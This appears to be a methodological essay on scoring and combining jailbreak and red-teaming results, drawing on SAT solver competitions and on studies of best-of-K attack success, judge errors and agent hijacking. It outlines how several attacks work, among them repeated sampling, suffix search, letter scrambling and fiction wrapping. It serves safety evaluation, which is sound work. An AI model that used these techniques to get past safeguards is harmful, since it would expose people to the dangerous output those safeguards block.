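An assessor can do this in a spreadsheet. Fréchette and colleagues also counted running times, which makes the calculation harder, but their method took 14 seconds for 33 solvers on an old laptop. The equal split doesn't work directly on scores from 1 to 10, or on results like "found in 9 of 16 audits". An assessor with such data has to choose a threshold first or use the full formula.

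### The 2014 SAT competition

Fréchette and colleagues recalculated the results of several SAT competitions this way. The table shows some of their figures for 2014, when the crafted track had 300 puzzles and the random track had 225. The researchers added a tiny bonus for speed, which is why one marginal contribution is slightly above zero.

| Solver | Track | Standalone result | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
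|---|---|---|---|---|
| glueSplit_clasp | crafted | 208 | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| SparrowToRiss | crafted | 206 | 0.00001 | 12.5 |
| Riss | crafted | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Riss.1 | crafted | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |
| dimetheus | random | 115 | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| BalancedZ | random | 101 | 2.0 | 18.1 |

SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value in the crafted track, but its marginal contribution was practically nothing because it solved no puzzle that every other entrant had missed. The Shapley value splits the credit for each puzzle equally among its solvers, and SparrowToRiss was good at puzzles that relatively few solvers could do. It earned 12.5 points on 206 puzzles, or about 0.06 per puzzle, as if it had typically shared the credit with about 15 others. Riss earned only 0.04 per puzzle, which corresponds to sharing with about 24 others.

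The two versions of Riss had Shapley values of 6.9 each, although their marginal contributions were zero. Fréchette and colleagues take this as a sign that a portfolio should include at least one of them. The Shapley values alone don't prove that, since many other solvers in the track also had zero marginal contributions and Shapley values of around 7, and the portfolio might not need either version of Riss. Fréchette and colleagues state clearly that the Shapley value isn't an automatic recipe for choosing a portfolio.

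In the random track, Dimetheus came first on all three scores. It solved 115 puzzles, including 16 that no other entrant solved. The rankings differ most when entrants solve many of the same puzzles. In an extreme case, the solver minipure came third from last on standalone results but second by Shapley value in the application track of the 2013 competition.

### Credit for arriving late

The Shapley value's symmetry is also a problem. If another team submits B a year after A, half of A's credit moves to B, even though B has found nothing new.

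Copies can also take credit from unrelated methods. Suppose a third team has a method D that works on a different principle but finds failures on the same six requests as A. In a portfolio of A, C and D, A and D score 3 each. If A's designers now submit B as well, the credit for those six requests is split three ways, and A, B and D get 2 each. The total for A's designers rises from 3 to 4 and the total for D's falls from 3 to 2, although the best-of-portfolio result is still 8.

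Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues describe the problem for solvers in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*. If one solver is a slight improvement on another, each gets roughly half the credit either would get alone, with a little more going to the improved version. The researchers think this split is reasonable for measuring how useful each solver is today, but not for rewarding whoever had the idea. To reward the idea, they propose a *temporal Shapley value*, which averages each solver's contribution only over chronological orders. Every solver from 2015 comes before every solver from 2016, and only solvers from the same year can swap places.

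Their example has three puzzles and four solvers.

| Solver | Year | Puzzles solved | Standalone result | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | x₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | x₂ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver 1 has the best standalone result but a temporal Shapley value of zero, because solvers 2 and 3 had covered both of its puzzles a year earlier. For the temporal version, the shortcut is to take the methods that found a failure on a test case, keep only those from the earliest year, and split the credit equally among them. If A dates from last year and B and C from this year, A gets 6, B gets 0 and C gets 2.

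Kotthoff and colleagues applied this measure to SAT solvers from 2007 to 2014. On random puzzles, dimetheus ranked first by the ordinary Shapley value but ninth by this measure, because strong early solvers could already solve many of the puzzles it was good at. The top three by this measure were all from 2007.

This is partly because the comparison starts in 2007, so the solvers from that year get credit for every puzzle they could solve, including any that older solvers had already solved. Kotthoff and colleagues mention related solvers from 1997 and 2005 that weren't in the comparison. An assessor who used the score for attacks on language models would also struggle to choose a starting date, and would need reliable dates for methods that people often post, modify and repost within weeks.

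The yearly totals are probably more useful than the individual scores. This year's total is the number of failures that this year's methods found and every earlier method missed. Kotthoff and colleagues used such totals to measure progress, and found almost no progress on random SAT puzzles in 2013. If methods A and B are from last year and C is from this year, the totals are 6 for last year and 2 for this year, so a reader can see that the rise from 6 to 8 comes from C.

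### What credit leaves out about the model

A regulator can't tell from these scores whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose an assessment uses two identical methods on ten harmful requests. Each method's marginal contribution is zero if the model fails none of the requests, but it is also zero if the model fails all ten, because the other method would have found every failure anyway. Percentage shares like Sparkle's have a similar flaw, because they add up to 100% whether the methods found two failures or two hundred.

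The Shapley value does distinguish those two models, giving each method 5 in one case and 0 in the other. But only the total is useful to a regulator, and that is the best-of-portfolio result the assessor had before dividing it up. The individual shares describe the methods. A's score of 3 in the ten-request example doesn't correspond to any three requests, and a regulator who read it as "A got three harmful answers" would be wrong, since A got six.

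Test cases on which no method succeeded also have no effect on credit. Xu and colleagues removed the puzzles that no solver could do before they measured contributions, which makes sense for comparing solvers because all of them did equally badly on those puzzles. When assessing a model, the cases on which every method failed may matter most. If the assessor added ninety requests and none of the three methods found a failure on them, the credits would still be 3, 3 and 2, but the share of requests with a known failure would fall from 80% to 8%.

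## The case for reporting every method separately

Instead of choosing between the best-of-portfolio result and the various scores for individual methods, an assessor can publish the results table, with a row for each method. The methods may measure different things, in which case combining them makes little sense. The table also lets readers calculate any of the scores themselves, which they couldn't do from a single published score.

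### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose a red team tries two attacks on a model and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these figures to distinguish the experiment's result, that the judge counted more successes for the first attack, from the claim that the first attack is better. That claim also covers requests nobody tested, and it depends on what "better" means.

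Statisticians call the 65% an *estimate* and the unknown quantity behind it an *estimand*. Here the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds, which has no definite value until someone specifies three things:

- what counts as a success, for example a response that experts would agree violates a written policy
- which harmful requests the attacker might make, and how likely each one is
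- what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

The judge and the list of test requests are only practical substitutes for the first two.

Published success rates also differ in how they combine attempts. Suppose an attacker has fifty ready-made prompts for getting around a model's refusals. One researcher might count a request as a success if any of the fifty works on it. Another might calculate a success rate for each prompt and report the highest. These two calculations gave 8 and 6 in the ten-request example. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that used the name "Top-1" for both.

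They give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. One study failed this condition because it gave one attack 392 tries per request and the other only one. The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate measures its estimand.

Judges are a common reason for failing the second condition. If a model's true failure rate is α, then

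expected success rate = (share of real failures the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both fail on half the requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, so the expected measured failure rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although both are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on each.

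Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

### When merging the rows makes sense

Suppose an assessor ignores the threat model and combines an attack program, an expert with two weeks, and an attack that alters the model's internal numbers, each scored by a different judge. The best-of-portfolio result then describes an attacker who has all three and is satisfied with any response that at least one judge would flag, and probably nobody's threat model includes such an attacker.

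The argument is much weaker when the methods share a threat model and a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues include the probability that at least one attack from a fixed set succeeds among the estimands they define, so they give no reason to avoid reporting it. The procedures don't have to be identical either. An assessor measuring toxic speech in Canada would need different tests for English and French, but could still compare the results if both tests used the same definition of toxic speech.

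Even a well-defined combined figure can mislead people about the case they care about. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, which is software that organises a model's work on a task. One scaffold splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines the answers. Across all models and benchmarks, this scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. But on a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone worried about sycophancy in Llama 4 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall figure.

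Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite of the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether a composite is worthless or quite good, so Gringras's conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on one seems right.

### Scores come from the table, but the table can't come from a score

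With three methods and ten requests, about 259 million results tables have a best-of-portfolio result of 8. A reader who also knows the three standalone results (6, 6 and 2) and the three marginal contributions (0, 0 and 2) can work out that A and B found the same six failures and that C found two others. But 1,260 tables are still possible, because none of the seven numbers identifies the requests on which the model failed. A developer needs that information to repair the model.

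Anyone with the table can calculate all seven numbers in a spreadsheet, along with scores the assessor never considered. To calculate Shapley values for past SAT competitions, Fréchette and colleagues needed to know which solver had solved which problem.

Solver competitions make this easy. CRIL publishes every solver's result on every instance, with a column for the best result, and ranks the solvers by several rules on the same page. The MiniZinc Challenge (2026), a yearly contest for solvers of problems such as scheduling, has a results page where visitors can recalculate the scores for any solvers and problems they select. The scoring software for SMT-COMP includes the rules used since 2015, according to Winterer and colleagues, so anyone can apply an old rule to new results.

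*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces a result for each question, but evaluators routinely discard these results once they have the total. To show that publishing them is practical, the paper introduces a public collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The analysis in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) was possible only because two benchmarks had published each agent's result on each task, which most benchmarks don't do. That paper recommends publishing a single file with one line for each agent and task, which would take almost no effort to produce.

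Other researchers rarely make up for missing information by running their own tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined about 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. Of the individual results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

But a grid of Fs and dashes isn't quite enough. A reader who prefers a different threshold for Petri needs the original scores, one who distrusts the judge needs the responses, and one who wants to compare attacks at ten tries apiece needs to know which try succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that faults in either of their two conditions often can't feasibly be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't good enough.

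Publishing harmful requests alongside the attacks that worked on them would also help attackers. But the scores don't depend on the wording of the requests, so an assessor could publish the grid with the test cases identified only by number and show the transcripts only to regulators or outside reviewers.

### Rankings that depend on the rule

Two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same methods in opposite orders, which is a reason not to publish only a ranking, even though that would be simpler. Solver competitions often use *penalised average runtime* (PAR), which is a solver's average time per instance, with a penalty for unsolved instances. PAR-2 counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit, and PAR-10 counts it as ten times the limit. The Sparkle challenge used PAR-2.

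The MiniZinc Challenge scores solvers with a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule. Each problem instance serves as a ballot that ranks the solvers, and a solver gets one point for every rival it beats. When two solvers give equally good answers, they split the point according to speed, so a solver that took time t gets u / (t + u) against a rival that took time u.

Both rules also work for attacks if we count tries instead of seconds. Suppose two attacks get up to 100 tries on each of five requests.

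| Attack | Requests 1–4 | Request 5 | PAR-2 (lower is better) | Borda points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 try each | no success | 40.8 | 3.6 |
| Thorough | 10 tries each | 10 tries | 10.0 | 1.4 |

Thorough wins on PAR-2 because Quick's one miss counts as 200 tries, but Quick wins on the Borda count because it was faster on four requests out of five. An attacker who needs an answer to request 5 should prefer Thorough, while someone who pays for each try and can accept a miss might prefer Quick.

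The same thing happened with real programs. Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022), in *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, compared six programs that choose which solver to run, using 15 collections of problems. One score, the "closed gap", is based on PAR-10 and is 0 for a program that matches the best single solver and 1 for one that matches the virtual best solver. Of the six programs, ASAP came first on this score and RF came last, but they swapped places on the MiniZinc score. RF was faster on 11,983 instances and ASAP on 3,618, but many of RF's wins were on easy instances, and ASAP solved more instances overall.

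Amadini and colleagues think it is fair to call ASAP the better program, but they criticise both scores. On one collection, RF got a closed gap of −19 although it solved more than 90% of the instances. The best single solver there was almost as good as the virtual best solver, so the formula divided RF's shortfall by a tiny number. They recommend presenting results on several measures.

Olivier Roussel, who wrote ppfolio, gave similar advice in his closing remarks when he presented the results of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026): "don't take the rankings too seriously!" In one of its two main tracks, the solver ranked second by PAR-2 had solved 348 instances, while the solver ranked sixth had solved 354.

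Another weakness of the Borda count is that a method's score depends on which other methods are included. Suppose attacks P and Q both succeed on all five requests, and someone adds Q′, a slightly slower copy of Q. The table uses the plain version of the rule, in which the faster attack gets the whole point.

| | P | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries on each of requests 1–3 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Tries on each of requests 4–5 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
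| Borda points without Q′ | 3 | 2 | – |
| Borda points with Q′ | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Adding the copy moves Q ahead of P, although neither attack has changed, because Q gains a point on every request by beating its own copy. PAR doesn't have this problem, because P averages 7.8 tries and Q averages 10 regardless of which other attacks are included.

The MiniZinc Challenge's rule of splitting points by speed would keep P ahead here, since Q and Q′ would share their points almost equally. But with a copy entered, each other entrant's comparison with the original still counts twice, which can change the order of two unrelated methods. The Challenge's rules allow the organisers to reject copies of a solver that differ only in their settings.

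Many AI leaderboards rank models by average win rate, which gives the same order as the Borda count. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and answer length in 57 school and university subjects. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already there, reversed their order. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. People could also exploit this by adding a clone of a model, which can raise the model by about eight places on average on some leaderboards, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026).

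One alternative is to compare models in pairs and prefer whichever does better on most measures. Other models can't affect a pair's result, but the results can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging rankings of three or more candidates can avoid both cycles and the influence of other candidates for all possible rankings, unless it lets a single voter decide everything or ignores unanimous preferences. The theorem doesn't apply to simple counts of failures, because they use more than rankings, but they leave out how much effort each failure took.

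### Choosing the favourable row

A serious objection is that a developer with twenty rows of results can quote the most flattering one. Selective reporting already happens. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, describes a subtler version. Some developers report only tests run with a model's safeguards on, which makes the model seem less dangerous than it might be if someone bypassed them.

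In these cases, a table that covered every method and named the model version in each row would have helped supply the missing information. But people can still quote a single row from a complete table. The best response is to choose the headline score before the results come in. The MiniZinc Challenge calculates three scores and specifies in its rules, in advance, which one decides the prizes.

Researchers can *preregister* a study, which means filing the planned analysis before they see the data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered its predictions and scoring rules before the researchers looked at how GPT-5.4 Thinking had behaved with real users. They later found an error in some of the registered estimates, published a corrected analysis, and disclosed that they had made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Because the original estimates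 were registered, readers could see what the researchers had changed and when.

Gringras also preregistered, and calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. One obstacle is that a public plan could reveal too much about a dangerous test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that government AI safety institutes run a registry with restricted access.

A headline score also helps most readers, who can't weigh twenty numbers and would otherwise probably average the rows in their heads or look only at the worst. *Position* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a combined score takes the lowest, the average or the highest of its parts, since each choice reflects a different degree of caution. This request concedes a good deal to the case for separate reporting. That case is convincing as a reason to publish the full table with the headline score,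 but much less convincing as a reason to omit the score.

### Rows that look alarming by chance

Suppose an assessor runs twenty methods on 100 requests each. Every method found failures on 10% of requests to last year's model, and this year's model is no worse. Each method still has about a 4% chance of finding 16 or more failures. If the methods' results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will, so a journalist looking through the table for bad news will probably find some.

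The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence when making many comparisons. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of comparisons, so 5% becomes 0.25% for each of twenty methods. The assessor would then treat a row as alarming only if it had 20 or more failures, and the chance of any false alarm in the table would fall to about 4%.

But this also makes real problems easier to miss. If one method's true failure rate has doubled to 20%, a threshold of 16 catches the change 87% of the time, and a threshold of 20 only 54%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommends publishing both the corrected and uncorrected results.

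If more testing is possible, the assessor can use the lower threshold, then use 100 new requests to retest any method that reaches it. A method whose failure rate hasn't changed has a 4% chance of reaching 16 failures again, while one whose rate has doubled has an 87% chance.

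## How repeated tries and false alarms inflate the best result

An exact copy of a method can raise the best-of-portfolio result only if the method's results vary between runs. They can vary because language models choose their words partly at random, and many of the programs that attack them also make random choices. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working on each of ten requests. One run finds three failures on average. If an assessor enters five identical copies, there is a 17% chance that none of them works on a given request, so the average best-of-portfolio result rises to about 8.3. Each copy gets a marginal contribution of about 0.7, although it can't do anything that the others can't.

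The model is the same in both assessments, so critics can argue that the best-of-portfolio result measures the testing budget more than the model. The usual reply is that attackers can also try five times.

### How a 1% chance becomes 98%

If an attack works with probability p on one try, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

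1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |

Tries add up across the methods in a portfolio. Ten methods with 50 tries each make 500 attempts on every request, even if the report describes each method's budget as modest.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on an average across requests can give a very inaccurate result. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing each time it is given any of ten requests. Another model never fails on nine of them and fails 10% of the time on the tenth. Both models have an average failure rate of 1% on a single try. After 392 tries at each request, the first model has failed on about 98% of the requests and the second on 10%.

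Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. The success rate on one try stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 tries rose. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

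### The virtual best solver's lucky runs

Some solvers make random choices, so they can be quick on one run and slow on the next. Competition organisers usually run each solver once per puzzle and credit the virtual best solver with the fastest time. Cameron and colleagues object that this overstates what a perfect selector could achieve. A selector has to choose a solver before the run, and a solver that was fastest once may have been lucky.

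They imagine a portfolio that consists only of copies of one randomised solver, so choosing among them gains nothing. In one version, the solver's running times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 700 seconds, so the fastest of n copies takes 700/n seconds on average. With 20 copies, the virtual best solver appears to take 35 seconds, but anyone who picks a copy and runs it will wait 700 seconds on average.

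To measure the effect on real solvers, Cameron and colleagues took 21 randomised solvers and 50 puzzles from the SAT competitions' random track. They ran every solver 50 times on every puzzle, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. For the usual estimate, they drew one run per solver at random and took the fastest. For the corrected estimate, they first found the solver with the best average on each puzzle, then used that solver's times, including its slow runs. They repeated both calculations on 10,000 random resamples of the puzzles. In the times below, an unsolved puzzle counts as ten times the limit.

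| | Average penalised time |
|---|---|
| Virtual best solver, usual estimate | 5,961 seconds |
| Virtual best solver, corrected estimate | 8,367 seconds |
| Best single solver | 21,350 seconds |

Luck accounted for about 15% of the apparent gap between the best single solver and the virtual best solver. Programs that choose among solvers, such as SATzilla, may therefore have been closer to perfect than they seemed. This overestimate of the gap grew as the researchers added randomised solvers and shrank as they averaged over more runs. Luck could have little effect on puzzles from practical applications, where the virtual best solver chose randomised solvers only 4% of the time, compared with 81% on random puzzles.

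CRIL treats a perfect oracle and a parallel run of all the entrants as equivalent, but they differ when the solvers are randomised. Someone who runs 21 solvers at once gets the fastest of the 21 times, so the usual estimate is fair for them. It is too optimistic for someone who has to pick one solver.

The same applies to the five copies of the attack. The corrected estimate is the success rate of a single copy picked for each request, which is 3 out of 10 however many copies the portfolio contains. An attacker who runs all five copies on every request breaks 8.3 out of 10 on average. Both numbers are correct, but the 8.3 doesn't show that any one copy can reliably break eight requests.

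### 392 tries against one

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They compared it with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, and they concluded that their attack was more effective.

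Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how many responses each method generated per request. Generation Exploitation took eight responses from each of 49 settings, for a total of 392, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and got a single response at the end. If a request has even a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. For a more even comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the strings that GCG produced along the way and counting the request as broken if any of them works.

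They also tested whether the settings mattered by taking 49 responses from each one. This was the experiment in which the single-try rate barely changed while the rate over 49 tries rose. Most of the advantage seems to have come from asking many times with some randomness, rather than from finding a setting that made the model more compliant.

Another study, by Junjie Chu and colleagues, compared 17 attacks on eight models and gave each attack about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests only once each as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of them. In Chu's study, the best attack scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but many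 of the attacks may have done no better than repeating the plain request.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can infer little from these results about today's models. But they show how much repeated tries can raise a success rate. The 83% figure is also suspect because of the judge.

### False alarms accumulate too

Each try gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag a harmless response. The earlier formula for judge error gives q, the chance that the judge flags the response on a single try. The chance of at least one flag in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a model that never fails, q is the judge's false-alarm rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 39.5% of entirely safe test cases over 50 tries. Over 392 tries it would flag 98%. A model that fails on 1% of tries,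 scored by a perfect judge, would produce the same figures, so evaluators can't distinguish the two models by their best-of-K results.

Even if a judge is 99% accurate on single responses, Nguyen and colleagues recommend also checking it on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many responses.

In their own experiment, they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When they had earlier sent each request only once, none of their three judges had flagged any response.

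| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal check by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the responses that the classifier passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. The classifier and the judge behind the 83% for plain requests both come from Huang and colleagues' work. If that judge overcounted to the same degree, the true figure could be closer to half of 83%, or about 42%. A rise from zero to about 42% is still large, and most of it probably reflects real failures that a single try missed.

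The 39.5% figure depends on the judge's mistakes being independent, and often they aren't. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96% of the time according to the refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A rule that looks for refusals will count such a response as a success nearly every time. If a judge's mistakes are concentrated on a few requests, extra tries spread them to fewer other requests, but repeating the test won't expose them.

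*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels, using responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless responses, the four judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This probably understates their overall accuracy, because the selection left out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But the best-of-K result depends entirely on flagged responses, so the judges' accuracy on those is what matters.

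One attack in the comparison makes random changes to the letters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. It looked like the best attack on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. But it dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people agreed were harmful.

That correction is appropriate when each request has only one flagged response, but too harsh when there are several. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had people check 400 flagged responses. When the judge had flagged only one try in a run, people agreed with it 54% of the time. But success rates over 50 tries barely fell after correction. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate fell from 65% to 62%.

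This is because most successful runs had several flagged responses. If each flag is right 54% of the time, the chance that five flags are all wrong is about 2%. This again assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and five flags on five back-translations would be no stronger evidence than one flag. Still, it suggests distinguishing a request on which the judge flagged 20 of 50 responses from one on which it flagged 1 of 10,000, whereas the best-of-portfolio result counts each as one failure.

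### Attackers also try again

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual mistake is to allow too few tries. Attackers can automate thousands of attempts and stop at the first success, so a test with one try per request makes a model look safer than it is. On this view, the success rate over K tries isn't inflated if real attackers get K tries.

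The US government has made the same point about *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. Weights & Biases summarises the results in *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

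Large numbers of tries matter even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may behave well in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, then forecast failures at up to a thousand times the tested volume from how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

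This reply seems right, but it only justifies a K chosen to match a particular threat, and assessors often choose K to fit their budget. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can try as often as their hardware allows. A user of a company's website may not get far, because the company can notice the attempts and close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites frequent account suspensions as one reason for leaving commercial models out of its study.

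Extra tries also help an attacker less if they can't recognise a success, as when a novice asks for dangerous technical instructions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a harmless version of this problem, in which a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and more tries can't make a passing program more likely to be right. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of tries was often below ten. An attacker who wants insulting text can easily tell whether a try succeeded, so a thousand tries may still be worthwhile.

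Even if attackers really do get 392 tries, that doesn't justify comparing two attacks after giving one 392 tries and the other a single try, or testing this year's model with more tries than last year's.

### Success at each number of tries

The obvious remedy is to report the success rate at several values of K, so that readers can look up the one that fits their threat. Beyer and colleagues did this for plain requests with no attack. For the figures below, the models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and an automated judge scored their responses. The second model is an older Llama with an added defence called circuit breakers.

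| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The defended model does much better throughout, but a developer who saw only its 1% might not guess that the rate reaches 13%.

An assessor who has kept the result of every try doesn't need a separate experiment for each K. If the judge flagged s out of M stored tries on a request, the chance that a random selection of K of them includes at least one flagged try is

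1 − C(M − s, K) / C(M, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one flagged try out of ten, for example, a random five would include it half the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula but warns that the tries have to be genuinely different. If neither the attack nor the model has any randomness, fifty tries are one try repeated fifty times. Its suggested check is to report how many distinct responses the model gave, as a share of K.

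Predicting results for more tries than were run is harder. If we estimate p for each request from, say, 100 tries and put it in the formula for 1,000, we treat every request with no successes as impossible to break. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% per try has a 61% chance of no successes in the first 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the probabilities for different requests follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution, which leaves room for small values above zero. For large numbers of tries, this gives a simple rule:

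share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n / N)^α

The exponent α comes from how the number of successes varies between requests. If half the requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.3, about a quarter will survive 1,000 tries.

A test of the rule covered 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simple approach. The attack that scrambles letters reached 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini, where the rule had predicted 89.4% and the simple approach 77.2%. That attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, and led by 17 points after 1,000. A ranking based on one try would have put the two attacks in the wrong order for any persistent attacker.

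However, the rule predicts the judge's verdicts, so an accurate forecast will include any false alarms the judge raises. Longer extrapolations are also risky. *The Great Pretender* (2026) builds on the same framework, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success doesn't follow one fixed power law as the number of tries grows. Its test set had only 400 requests, so the far end of its curve depended on the few that were hardest to break.

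### What counts as an equal budget

Comparisons need the same K for each method, but the same number of tries can take very different amounts of work. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate the one response it normally asks for, and the rest to search for the attack string. They therefore compare attacks at equal computation. The better unit depends on what limits the attacker. The number of messages matters more if a company closes accounts after twenty suspicious messages, while computation matters more if the attacker has downloaded the model and has a fixed budget for renting chips.

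Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that wraps the request in layers of fiction and one that repeatedly rewords it.

| | Fiction | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets (1 response and up to 25 responses) | 32% | 64% |
| Up to 5 responses each | 66% | 16% |

Giving both attacks the same number of responses doesn't make the comparison fair either. The rewording attack uses each attempt to improve the next, and it originally started from five different points. To cut its budget, the researchers reduced these to one, which may have weakened the attack more than having fewer tries did. Plotting both attacks' results at several budgets would give a fairer comparison than either row of the table.

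Chouldechova and colleagues also want any new attack to beat plain repetition. If an attack gets 50 tries per request, the assessor should send the undisguised request 50 times at the same settings and score it with the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also sending the undisguised request just once, to separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of extra tries. Suppose a portfolio breaks eight requests out of ten, and plain repetition with the same number of tries breaks seven. The model still has eight known failures, but the portfolio's attack methods deserve credit for only one.

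### Confirming a failure without losing the rare ones

In a safety assessment, counting a failure only if it happens again on a fresh run can throw out real failures along with false ones. The rule works for lucky solvers because the question there is how well the chosen solver will do next time. The table shows four kinds of request after a search with 50 tries. The last two columns apply to a response that the judge flagged, and the last one assumes an expert who makes no mistakes.

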